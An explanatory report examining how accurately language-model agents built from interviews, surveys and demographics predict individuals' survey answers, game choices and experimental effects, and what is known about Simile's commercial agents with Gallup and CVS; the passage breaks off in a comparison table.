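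Most of the combined agents' accuracy gaps between groups are about the same size as the gaps in how consistently people repeat their own answers, or smaller. Every type of agent was least accurate for people who had not finished high school and for households with incomes under $10,000. These groups also changed their own answers most over the two weeks, so part of the gap reflects answers that nobody could have predicted reliably. Whatever the cause, clients still get agents that are wrong more often for poorer and less educated people.

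Some of these comparisons rest on few people. Only 2.3 per cent of the sample, about 24 participants, had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6 per cent. The income comparison put everyone above $25,000 into one group, so it cannot show whether agents are more accurate for the rich than for the middle class.

Peng and colleagues' agents were more accurate for political moderates, while the Stanford interview and combined agents were least accurate for them. Differences in scoring may explain this. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers, which rewards guesses near the middle of the scale, where moderates' answers often fall. The GSS score counts only exact matches, and someone who sides with the left on one issue and the right on the next is hard to match exactly.

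## Do the agents predict what people do as well as what they say?

Park argues that collecting life stories helps a model use what people say to predict what they do. Most of the tests described so far cannot check this, because they compare an agent's answers with a person's. The Stanford study offers a partial check, since its participants also made choices that affected how much money they took home. Neither the interviews nor the surveys made the agents more accurate at predicting those choices.

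### Five games played for money

Park and colleagues had participants play five games that economists use to study generosity, trust and cooperation. In the dictator game, a participant receives $5 and decides how much to give to another participant, who has no say. In the public goods game, four people receive $4 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and split equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who contributed it. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $8, but a player who keeps their $4 while the other three contribute everything ends up with $10.

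The trust game counts as two games because participants played both roles. The first player receives $3 and can send some of it to a second player. The second player receives triple the amount sent and decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, that person gets $8 and the other gets $2, so defecting pays $2 more whatever the other person does. Participants knew that one of the games would determine their bonus, but not which one.

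The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between an agent's choice and that of the person it was modeled on. A lower number means a closer match.

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Survey agents | 0.29 |
| Agents with both interview and survey | 0.29 |
| Interview agents | 0.28 |
| The sample's average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
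| Demographic agents | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned model, demographics only | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey | 0.24 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences among the prompted agents could easily be due to chance. None clearly did better than guessing the sample's average choice for everyone, which is an easy standard to beat because an average is often a poor guess on this measure. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64 per cent of participants cooperated. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, guessing 0.64 for everyone gives an average error of 0.46, while guessing 1 for everyone gives 0.36. The model fine-tuned on demographic facts predicted the same five choices for every participant, and its error was still lower than that of any prompted agent.

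The interviews contained a little information about who was more generous. Within each game, the correlation across people between the agents' choices and the real ones averaged 0.11 for interview agents and 0.04 for demographic agents. The correlation between people's own choices two weeks apart was only 0.44. In a group of 200 participants, people repeated their exact choice only 53 per cent of the time, so no method could have predicted these games very precisely.

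Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 did not make the interview agents more accurate in the games. Their average error went from 0.284 to 0.285, while the demographic agents' error fell from 0.304 to 0.274, making them more accurate than the interview agents. Park said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that the ability of mainstream models to simulate people has "sort of plateaued", because their developers aim for rational machines that solve problems with objective answers. The interview agents' results in the games fit that explanation, but their GSS results improved with the newer model.

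### Are the agents too rational?

Park and colleagues also checked the agents' play in the games for hyper-rationality, the better-than-human logic that Peng and colleagues had seen in their own agents. For each game, they worked out which choice would have earned the most money against the actual participants. Giving nothing, returning nothing, contributing nothing and defecting all pay best. The exception is the first player in the trust game, who earns the most by sending everything, because second players returned 47 per cent of the tripled money on average and sending pays whenever they return more than a third.

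The hyper-rationality score measures how much closer the agents' average choice was to the most profitable choice than people's average choice was. It is averaged over the five games, and a game counts as zero if the agents were further from the most profitable choice than people were. Demographic agents scored 0.042, and agents given both interview and survey data scored 0.043. People's second round of choices scored 0.013 when compared with their first.

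The agents' choices in three of the games don't look coldly calculated. The table includes the generic agent, which has no information about anyone.

| | Generic agent | Demographic agents | Agents with both | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 50% | 54% | 52% | 68% |
| Share of money put into the common pot | 50% | 56% | 56% | 74% |
| Players who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 98% | 70% | 64% |

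Only the agents' small contributions to the pot count as too rational. That gap of 18 percentage points adds 0.036 to the average over five games, which is about four-fifths of the combined agents' score. In the trust game the agents sent less than people did, which would have cost them money. In the prisoner's dilemma the demographic agents almost always cooperated, which no selfish player would do. Language models have played cooperatively before. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites earlier work in which they were more cooperative and altruistic than people.

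Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's default choices, which are to split the money evenly and to cooperate. Information about the person moved the agents away from the default in the prisoner's dilemma, but hardly at all in the other two games. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal people's values and how they see themselves, but not how these affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake. Earlier research, some of it by co-author Willer, found that the chance to gain a good reputation increases generosity more among self-interested people than among generous ones. A model would need information about both the person and the situation to predict that. One remedy Park and colleagues propose is a questionnaire in which people divide imaginary sums between themselves and others.

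Fine-tuning changed the error without removing it. The fine-tuned model, trained partly on other participants' choices in the games, sent 90 per cent of the money in the trust game and put 90 per cent into the common pot, well above what people did in either game. But its hyper-rationality score was only 0.044, all of it from the trust game, where the generous choice is also the profitable one: (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 5 = 0.044. The model had learned a typical choice and predicted it for nearly everyone. This lowered its average error, but a company could not use it to find out which people are generous.

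### Five experiments with exaggerated effects

Companies often care more about whether a change, such as a new message or a lower price, would make a difference than about what a particular person would choose. Researchers test this with randomised experiments, in which different groups see different versions. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with their participants and gave each agent the version its source person had seen.

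In one study, people read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medications, on purpose or by accident. The participants then chose which tasks to do, some of which involved assigning blame. In another, people imagined being a typist with a strong or weak bargaining position and decided whether to offer a client a free sample. Most of the five studies measure how people say they would respond to an imagined situation, so they are a weaker test of behaviour than the games.

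The standard measure of an experiment's effect, called Cohen's d, is

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ spread of answers within the groups

The last two columns of the table show how many people a researcher would need in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For the fairness experiment, they show the total number, because everyone in it responded to both versions.

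| Experiment | Effect in people | Agents with both | Demographic agents | People needed, from real effect | People needed, from agents' effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and blame | 0.41 | 0.81 | 2.52 | 94 | 25 |
| Fairness and disappointment | 0.37 | 2.71 | 5.61 | 45 | 4 |
| Stepping into a friends' quarrel | 0.90 | 5.18 | 7.38 | 21 | 3 |
| Dehumanizing a stranger | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.23 | 10,075 | 4,265 |
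| Bargaining power and trust | 0.33 | 1.62 | 32.37 | 145 | 8 |

The combined agents overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 5.2 for interview agents and 8.2 for demographic agents. For the combined agents, a little over a third of the exaggeration came from agents in the same group answering too much alike, which makes the denominator of the effect size too small. The rest came from agents reacting too strongly to the difference between the versions. In an extreme case, the typist experiment, all 513 demographic agents in one group made the same choice, while only one of the 539 in the other group made it.

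The sample size a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, d, so a researcher who plans on an effect 4.9 times too large will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24). The typist experiment needs 145 people per group, but this researcher would recruit about six, or eight after adjusting the calculation for a small sample. With eight people per group, the study would detect the real effect only about one time in ten, and the researcher would probably conclude that bargaining power makes no difference. A company that tests a new price on too few customers could make the same mistake.

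Across the five experiments, the combined agents' effect sizes correlated with people's at 0.92. With so few experiments, the margin of error runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The correlation is high mostly because the agents identified the largest and smallest effects. The other three effects were close together in people, and the agents gave the smallest value of the three to the one that was largest in people.

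The result on dehumanization is more encouraging. The original study found that people were more willing to harm a stranger for money if the description left out his name and personality. The Stanford participants showed no clear effect, and neither did their interview and combined agents. Only the demographic agents showed the published effect. In this case, at least, the agents with interviews did more than repeat a finding that could have been in the model's training data.

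Fine-tuning brought the median exaggeration down to 1.0, meaning none, but the training data included other participants' responses to the same five experiments. Even then, the model predicted no effect for the fairness experiment and twice the real effect for the blame experiment.

### Larger tests of predicting experiments

Much larger collections of experiments suggest that language models are quite good at predicting which version will have more effect. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 US survey experiments, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants, for *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Nature, 2026). They had GPT-4 answer as a range of hypothetical Americans under each condition and compared the average answers. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled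 forecasts of human volunteers. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

The correlation remained high for studies that were not public before the model's training data ended, so its predictions could not all have come from memorized answers. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

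Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 also exaggerated effects, to around twice their real size, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. That is much less than the Stanford study's factor of 4.9. The larger collection is the better guide to what is typical, but the factor clearly varies. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, put the range in earlier work at 2 to 10, and report that models got the direction of significant effects wrong 10 to 32 per cent of the time.

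Ashokkumar and colleagues used invented respondents, so a company that only wants to know which of two messages works better may not need agents modelled on real people. The Stanford results point the same way. Agents built from people's short self-written paragraphs had a correlation of 0.94 across the five experiments, as high as any agents with interviews. The interviews were more useful for reducing the exaggeration. (Willer, who holds equity in Simile, is an author of both studies.)

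Models seem to be worse at predicting who will respond to a change than at predicting its overall effect. According to a review of earlier work in *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A company that asks whether a discount works better on new customers than on loyal ones is asking about an interaction.

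Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve predictions by training a model on past experiments. Their data set, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, all from a US programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples. They trained the model to produce each person's real answer to a question, given the person's demographic traits and the version of the experiment they saw. They then measured how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the distribution of real ones.

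Training a 14-billion-parameter model reduced this distance by 26 per cent on experiments the model had never seen, and the trained model did 13 per cent better than GPT-4o. (The conference abstract by Kolluri and colleagues gives 36 per cent instead of 26.) When the training data included some versions of an experiment, the improvement on its other versions was 71 per cent. Firms that have run experiments on their customers may therefore benefit considerably from training a model on the results. Two of the four authors, Park and Bernstein, are founders of Simile, which is taking the same approach with its collection of randomised trials.

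### Would records of behaviour help?

Nearly all of these experiments still measure answers to questions. Participants can say they would buy something without spending any money. Field experiments are a better test because they observe people in ordinary life. *The AI interviewer* reports that Chen and colleagues predicted the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments with about 78 per cent accuracy. That is promising for predicting average behaviour, although the experiments came from published research that may have been in the model's training data. Predicting an average outcome also does not require knowing what any one person will do.

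For individuals, Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to what people say about themselves. They cite *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) by Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, which Park and Bernstein also worked on. In that research, a model used a record of a person's everyday computer use, collected in the background with their consent. The model predicted the person's later behaviour accurately, and its stated confidence was a good guide to how often it was right.

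The games provide some support for the idea. Participants' choices two weeks earlier predicted their new ones with an average error of 0.21, lower than that of any agent given a two-hour interview. But those earlier choices were in the same games. Survey answers likewise helped most on closely related survey questions, and records of behaviour may have the same limit. A pharmacy's purchase history would probably be good for predicting what a customer buys there next month, but it might be much less useful for predicting how they would respond to a service that doesn't exist yet.

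The other proposal is to train models on large numbers of human choices. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments. Depending on the task, it accounted for from just under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent of the variation in people's responses. Such training can correct a model's errors about people in general, such as its tendency to split money evenly. Distinguishing one person from another is harder, and the fine-tuned Stanford model predicted the same choices for nearly everyone. Purchase or computer-use records might supply the missing personal information, but Park and colleagues leave to future research whether adding them would improve the agents' predictions or reduce hyper-rationality.

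## Can a bank of agents stand in for a population?

Many clients want to know about a group rather than any one person. A company deciding whether to launch a product, for example, wants to know how many people would buy it. An agent bank could get that number right while getting many individuals wrong, as long as the mistakes cancel out. Wang and Siu's interview agents came close to this, matching the spread of office workers' ratings much better than they matched each worker's ratings. But agents' mistakes often lean in the same direction, which keeps them from canceling out.

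### When mistakes cancel and when they add up

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a policy, and 500 say yes. Suppose also that agents modelled on these people get 270 of the answers wrong, roughly the error rate of the best prompted agents in the Stanford study. If 135 of the mistakes turn a yes into a no and 135 turn a no into a yes, the bank's count of supporters is still 500. If all 270 turn a no into a yes, the count is 770. Individual accuracy is 73 per cent in both cases.

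Making the bank bigger removes only the random part of the error. For n agents whose errors each have variance σ², and where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors,

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and ρ stays the same. If the agents' errors have a correlation of just 0.05, an average over 1,000 agents is about as precise as an average over 20 agents with independent errors.

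Agents' errors are correlated because the same language model writes all the answers. 50+1, a site that averages opinion polls, excludes synthetic polls for this reason. Synthetic polls draw on similar public text, similar demographic assumptions and sometimes earlier polls, so adding more of them does not offset errors the way combining independent surveys does. The Verasight experiment is consistent with this. If the errors had been independent, using ten times as many simulated respondents would have cut the error by about two-thirds, but Morris and colleagues found that it made almost no difference. They did not use interviews, so the result does not show how strongly errors are correlated among agents built from interviews.

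Trying to be right about each person can distort the total. Suppose that, judging from their interviews, each of 100 people has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a policy. The best guess for each person is that they support it. A bank that predicts this way will be right about 70 people, the most anyone could expect, but it will show unanimous support. Park and colleagues warn that agents can predict individuals well and still understate how much people differ. One alternative is to have each agent give a probability and add these up. That would give the correct total of 70 here, but only because the probabilities in the example are accurate.

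### Six distortions in the Stanford study

Park and colleagues measured six such distortions in the agents' GSS answers. Three of them concern one question at a time, and an invented example shows how they differ. Ten people and their agents each rate a product from 1 to 5.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

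Both groups average 3, so the agents' average is not biased, but their ratings are less spread out. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.10 for the agents and 1.41 for the people, a ratio of 0.77. The third measure is the distance between the two distributions. To match the people, one agent would have to move from 3 to 1 and another from 3 to 5, a total of four steps, or 0.4 per agent. Although the average is right, a company looking for its keenest customers, those who answer 5, would find half as many as there really are.

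The other three distortions concern how answers to different questions are related. The table gives all six for the Stanford study. In the table, "both" means agents given the interview and the survey answers.

| Distortion | How it is measured | Demographic agents | Agents with both | People | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Gap between agents' and people's averages, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
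| Compressed variance | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between distributions | Steps each answer would have to move, on average | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-correlated answers | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of all variation that a single underlying scale explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
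| Ideological sorting | Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |

A real person's answer to one GSS question is a poor guide to their answer to another, and where they place themselves between liberal and conservative is only a modest guide to the rest. The demographic agents' answers were much more closely connected. The single scale that best separates the agents explains 43 per cent of the differences in their answers, three times as much as for people. This is not surprising, because the prompt gave the model only five facts about each person, and two of them were ideology and party.

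A company that used such answers to group its customers would find a few distinct types and miss the people who don't fit any of them. A political campaign could make a worse mistake by dismissing voters who agree with it on only one issue.

Adding the interview and survey answers narrowed each of the six gaps by between about half and two-thirds, but none disappeared, and the remaining differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Interviews alone narrowed the gaps less. Across eight distortions (these six plus exaggerated experimental effects and hyper-rationality), the median reduction was 42 per cent for interview agents, 40 per cent for survey agents and 53.5 per cent for agents with both. Park and colleagues had registered a plan for their analysis in advance, but it did not include the distortion measures.

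A low score on one of these measures can come from noise rather than a closer likeness to people. Agents built from people's short self-written paragraphs had the weakest correlations between answers and the least collapse onto one dimension. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise because the same agents were also the least accurate about individuals and compressed the spread of answers.

A more accurate model does not necessarily give more varied answers. The answers of demographic agents running on GPT-4o varied almost as much as those of real people, whereas agents running on the newer and more accurate Claude Opus 5.5 had only 70 per cent of the human spread. Part of the problem may be how companies turn a raw language model into an assistant. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, combined 20 data sets on human behaviour into one test and found that training models to follow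 instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them where opinion is divided. The best model tested scored 40.8 out of 100.

Fine-tuning did the most to reduce the distortions. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model closed 62 to 77 per cent of the gap on the six measures. It needed the personal data to do this, since a model fine-tuned on demographics alone closed a median of only 28 per cent across all eight measures. But the training data included other people's answers to the same questions the model had to predict. A company asking about a new product has no such answers until it surveys some real people, although it might need fewer than for a full survey.

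### How far do studies of demographic agents apply?

Most research on simulated populations has used agents with much less information than a Stanford interview provides. In an early example, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as people with various demographic profiles. Its averages were close to those of a real survey, but its answers varied too little.

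In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) gave 28 language models demographic profiles, had them answer 52 attitude questions from the 2024 GSS, and compared the pattern of correlations among their answers with that of the real respondents. Across the models, the agents' opinions were much more strongly correlated than people's. Holding demographic traits constant weakened these correlations far more for the agents than for people, so the agents' opinions tended to go together because they followed from the demographic profiles. The agents also overemphasized the main divide in public opinion and lacked the secondary patterns that real respondents showed.

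The same thing happens outside the United States. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares 14,000 simulated respondents with the real people they were based on. Each was built from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, which covered 28 countries. Across 15 attitude questions, the real participants' answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the simulated answers along about five. The models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, seemed to apply a simple rule to a handful of attributes, substituting others when some were unavailable.

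A company that uses a bank of agents to study a market segment may not learn how the people in it differ. If the bank contains agents based on 200 mothers under 40 and the model relies on a few facts that the mothers all share, the agents will give similar answers.

Errors can also be larger for some groups than for others. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, a US organization that runs its own large surveys, tested whether AI-generated surveys could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. They based the prompts for their "digital twins" on a list of profile variables instead of an interview. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also report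 that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A model that gives everyone in a group that group's most likely answer would produce both errors.

The Stanford agents did not show a strong partisan tilt. On 92 questions related to ideology, demographic agents leaned liberal by 0.03 standard deviations and combined agents leaned conservative by 0.01. That does not contradict Pew's finding about Republicans, because agents can have almost no overall tilt and still make large errors about one party's supporters.

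None of these four studies gave a model a person's own account of their life, so they don't show how much an interview would help. They are good evidence against building a bank from demographic profiles, and they identify problems worth checking for in a bank built from interviews. The Stanford results suggest that interviews help a good deal, but that the agents' answers still differ from people's.

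Researchers at Prolific, a company that supplies human participants for online studies, did include interviews. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and had an AI interview them. They then simulated the survey with agents given no information, demographics only, or demographics plus the full interview transcript. They concluded that simulation is suitable for exploratory work, such as finding which way opinion leans, but should not replace measurement. Prolific would lose business if agents replaced people, but Park and colleagues, three of whom founded a company that sells agents, reached a similar conclusion. They write that any use requiring accurate distributions of opinion needs validation against real answers.

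Election results allow a direct check on totals. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data was typically off by 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties in 14 Senate races, compared with 6.4 points for averages of real polls on the same day. Fourteen races are too few to read much into a two-point difference, and the real polls were not very accurate either. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more closely, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people for their views.

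### The people who agree to be interviewed

The "people" column in the Stanford table describes the study's 1,052 participants, not the US population. Even perfect agents would reproduce only the opinions of those who took part. A bank therefore has two sources of error: the agents differ from the people they were built from, and those people differ from the population the client cares about.

The second depends on recruitment. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, usually to earn rewards for answering surveys. Only people selected at random, typically from a list of home addresses, can join a probability panel. Two companies could use the same model and interview and still get different results from their banks because one recruited from an opt-in panel and the other from a probability panel.

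The Stanford participants came from an opt-in panel. The recruitment firm Bovitz set quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party, but did not fill all of them exactly. Democrats made up 35.3 per cent of the sample against a target of 27.0, and Southerners 30.2 per cent against 38.0. Dropout added further selection after recruitment. By the firm's count, 1,052 of the 1,458 people who finished the first round completed the second. Quotas also cannot correct for traits they don't cover, such as willingness to talk to an AI about one's life for two hours.

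Pollsters usually deal with an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. Agents can be weighted too, but this works badly when a group is very small. The study had about 24 people without a high school diploma, and each would have to count about 4.6 times to bring the group up to its target share. The agents were also least accurate for this group, so weighting would magnify some of the bank's worst errors.

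Opt-in panels also attract people who answer carelessly or dishonestly to collect the reward. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five automated accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own probability panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 per survey, so a cheater would make about $22 a month. Bogus respondents are hard to remove. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that one, checking respondents against voter records, increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

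A two-hour spoken interview is harder to fake than a page of tick-boxes, though software that can hold a conversation has made it easier. An undetected fake would also do more damage in an agent bank than in an ordinary poll, where it spoils only one set of answers. The agent built from a fake interview would affect every question that clients put to the bank until someone removed that agent.

### When the interviews get old

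Bovitz's recruits gave their interviews in the summer of 2024. Some have since changed jobs, married or changed their minds, but their agents still depend on what they said then. All the participants were at least 18 when they took part, so by the end of 2026 the bank was also missing 18- and 19-year-olds.

The published accuracy figures are for fresh interviews. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with reliability estimates that earlier researchers had made from GSS panels, which return to the same people every two years. The two-week consistency was higher on 108 of 131 questions. The questions with the least reliable answers in the panels were mostly also the least consistent over two weeks, so some of the instability has little to do with the passage of time. An agent's accuracy should still decline as its interview ages, but the Stanford study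 does not measure how fast.

An old bank of agents can still give the right population total if as many people turn against a policy as come round to it. But a recession or a scandal moves many people the same way at once, and the bank will miss that shift unless the model can infer how each person reacted. A model trained after the event may have information about it, but the models that Li and colleagues tested tended to underestimate how often people change their minds.

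Interviews may also lose some of their main advantage as they age. In the Stanford study, interview agents did best on facts and behaviour, and some facts, such as whether someone has a job, might change within a month. A short follow-up survey could update these, provided the company is still in touch with the people it interviewed. Repeating the full interviews would cost more. The Stanford participants received $60 each for the first round, so paying all 1,052 again would cost about $63,000, plus the cost of replacing those who refuse.

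## What is known about Simile's commercial agents and their accuracy?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from agents built for research. Simile builds its commercial agents from other people's data, with shorter interviews and a model it trains itself, so they could be better or worse than the agents in the Stanford study. Most of the public information about them comes from Simile, its investors and two partners, CVS Health and Gallup. They have explained quite a lot about how Simile makes its agents, but they have made several claims about accuracy without the details an outsider would need to check them.

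### From interviews to a model

In the Latent Space podcast episode *Simulation*, Park divided Simile's data into interviews, observations and experiments. The interviews cover people's lives broadly, including childhood memories and first loves. The observations include purchase records and material gathered from the web. Park considers the experiments perhaps the most important, because they show what makes people change their behaviour. For example, a company that hears its sales will fall in six months mostly wants to know how to prevent it.

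Simile runs many experiments itself. Park thinks an experiment measures behaviour only if the participant's decision has real consequences. In one design he describes, people shop in an online store and receive whatever they buy. This is a strength, because most of the published experiments used to test agents only ask people what they would do.

Simile also uses surveys, which Park described on Sequoia Capital's podcast as an efficient way to collect facts and broad opinions. Combining them with interviews makes sense, because the most accurate prompted agents in the Stanford study had both.

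Park says Simile always trains two separate models, one for individuals and one for populations. Bain Capital Ventures says each of Simile's agents corresponds to one person, which fits the individual model. The population model predicts how a group, such as Californians in their twenties, would respond, based on a description of that group. Park did not explain which model produces the figures that clients see. If the population model does, clients are seeing predictions about groups rather than answers from agents that each represent a real person.

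Simile changes its models' weights through further training, which Park calls post-training. Park thinks a prompt is enough when a model has already learned how people behave in a situation, but he thinks today's models often haven't. He also sees early signs of a scaling law, a predictable improvement in accuracy as data and computing power increase. When a host asked for the curve, Park gave no figures.

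Park says Simile collects data from tens of thousands of people every week. According to *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, the company has supplemented its data with input from a few million people around the world. Simile can reuse an agent in any number of later studies. Park defends this reuse by saying that traits such as risk tolerance hardly change, although he accepts that habits such as how often someone visits CVS do change.

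When he described the training, Park did not name the model that Simile starts from or say how many of those few million people gave an interview. Some may have contributed only a few survey answers. The Stanford agents with both an interview and survey answers scored 72.8 per cent on the GSS, compared with 60.4 per cent for demographic agents, so the accuracy of each commercial agent probably depends heavily on how much information it is built from.

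### A confidence score for every answer

Simile also offers "a confidence model which predicts the accuracy of every simulation", according to the trade publication Daily Research News. A client could use it to decide which results to check with real customers. Sri Narasimhan, the CVS executive who asked the agents about pet medicine, writes in *The Flight Simulator for Management*, a CVS Health white paper on the company's work with Simile, that the model gives each simulation a score from 0 to 100 per cent and that each organization chooses how high a score it requires.

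Narasimhan names two of the factors behind the score. One is the probability that the language model assigns to its own output. A probability of 95 per cent for one option indicates more certainty than a probability of 40 per cent. The other is how well the agents do in back-tests, where they answer old questions whose results the company already knows.

A confidence score is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of results scored 80 are accurate. Both factors behind Simile's score could mislead on an unfamiliar question. Language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. In the Stanford study's typist experiment, the demographic agents in each group answered almost unanimously, though bargaining power made little difference to real people. A back-test is informative only if the old question resembles the new one. The score may therefore be least reliable for new kinds of product,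 where clients most need it.

Park and Bernstein worked on a system whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, though it predicted people's computer use from detailed records of their computer use. Narasimhan does not report how often CVS's high-scoring results were right, or define what counts as accurate.

### Gallup's pilot

Gallup is well placed to test Simile's method because it can keep asking the same people new questions. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of its US panel completed in-depth interviews, which Gallup and Simile used to create agents. Gallup selects panel members at random, so these agents should represent the country better than agents built from an opt-in panel. Marlar and Ritter say that Gallup is comparing simulated answers with panel members' real ones for individual respondents, whole surveys and the population.

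In early results for the general population, they found the simulated answers "close enough to approximating human responses for us to warrant continued exploration", especially on questions close to the interview topics. They give no error figures and have not yet reported how well the agents predict individuals or smaller groups. These results may justify more research, but they don't show that the agents are accurate enough for business decisions. On its home page, however, Simile already describes its platform based on Gallup's panel as "empirically validated".

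Gallup and Simile are now building agent banks on other subjects. Marlar and Ritter plan to measure:

- how far accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics
- how much accuracy improves as the agents receive more information
- how well agents reproduce known patterns across demographic groups
- whether they perform consistently across question formats and answer scales
- how quickly their predictions get worse as the world changes and nobody updates them

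The Stanford study could not answer all of these questions. For example, its follow-up came after only two weeks, so it could not show how agents' accuracy changes over a longer period. Gallup's findings on this would help clients decide how often to pay for new interviews.

Marlar and Ritter promise that Gallup will not use simulated answers to produce its published population estimates or to replace real respondents in its tracking research. They also promise never to present simulated answers as human ones, and to publish their test results, including any limitations. At the end of May 2026, the recent posts on Gallup's *Methodology Blog* included the announcement of the research but no results.

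Gallup, which calls its validation independent, is Simile's commercial partner, and Simile's website invites customers to join a waiting list for their joint product. Gallup has strong reasons to be honest because its main business depends on people trusting its numbers, but a test by an organization with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

### Known answers at CVS

CVS adjusts Simile's agents using its own data, which can include old surveys, customer support contacts and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different customers different versions of something. Narasimhan reports that in internal tests the adjusted agents reproduced findings CVS already had, "with agreement rates up to 95%". That figure is the best result, so the average could be much lower. The white paper doesn't define agreement or give the number of findings.

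Reproducing known answers is also a weaker test than predicting new ones, partly because the agents may already contain the known answers. If CVS used an old survey to adjust its agents, they could reproduce that survey's results without being able to predict new ones. Narasimhan does not say whether CVS tested the agents on findings it had not used to adjust them.

Even without such an overlap, people can keep changing a system until it matches what they already know. Suppose a company has 20 old findings, each with two possible outcomes, and a system that guesses at random. The system will get about ten right, but if the company tries 50 versions, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will get 15 or more right. The company might reasonably adopt that version, but it would still be right only about half the time on new questions. There is no evidence that CVS did this, but a score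 on old findings cannot rule it out.

Some known findings are also easy to guess. CVS knew that patients' experience affects whether they take their medicine and wanted to know which parts mattered most, so it had the agents choose repeatedly between competing factors. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly came first, followed by conveniences such as easy refills. This ranking is plausible, but a pharmacist or an ordinary chatbot might well have given the same one. Narasimhan does not compare the agents with either.

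In another project, CVS put about 50 of its past studies into the agents and used the agents to look for unmet needs. This may be a good way to search a large archive. But CVS can't also use those studies as an independent test of the agents' accuracy, because the agents were built with them.

Narasimhan's more important claim is that the agents "anticipated the direction and relative magnitude of new results ahead of fieldwork". Predicting results before fieldwork is the right kind of test, but he does not report how many results there were or how often the agents were wrong. Getting the direction right is not very hard, since language models did so without any interviews for 68 to 90 per cent of significant effects in earlier research on published experiments.

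The white paper is much more specific about speed. For a national launch of pet prescriptions, CVS used the agents to explore owners' feelings and then test six concepts, which took three days instead of two to three months. Narasimhan believes the chosen concepts were more likely to lead to prescriptions, but he gives no sales figures. He recommends that companies report accuracy for each customer segment, compare simulation with their existing methods and publish regular audits of accuracy and bias. CVS could make its case much stronger by publicly following this advice. It treats live studies as the deciding evidence for high-stakes decisions.

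### Where did the 2.9 million responses come from?

CVS describes its programme as "grounded on 2.9 million consented responses from more than 400,000 participants". These figures are close to those for SocSci210, the public collection of experiments that Kolluri and colleagues used to train a model.

| | CVS programme | SocSci210 |
|---|---|---|
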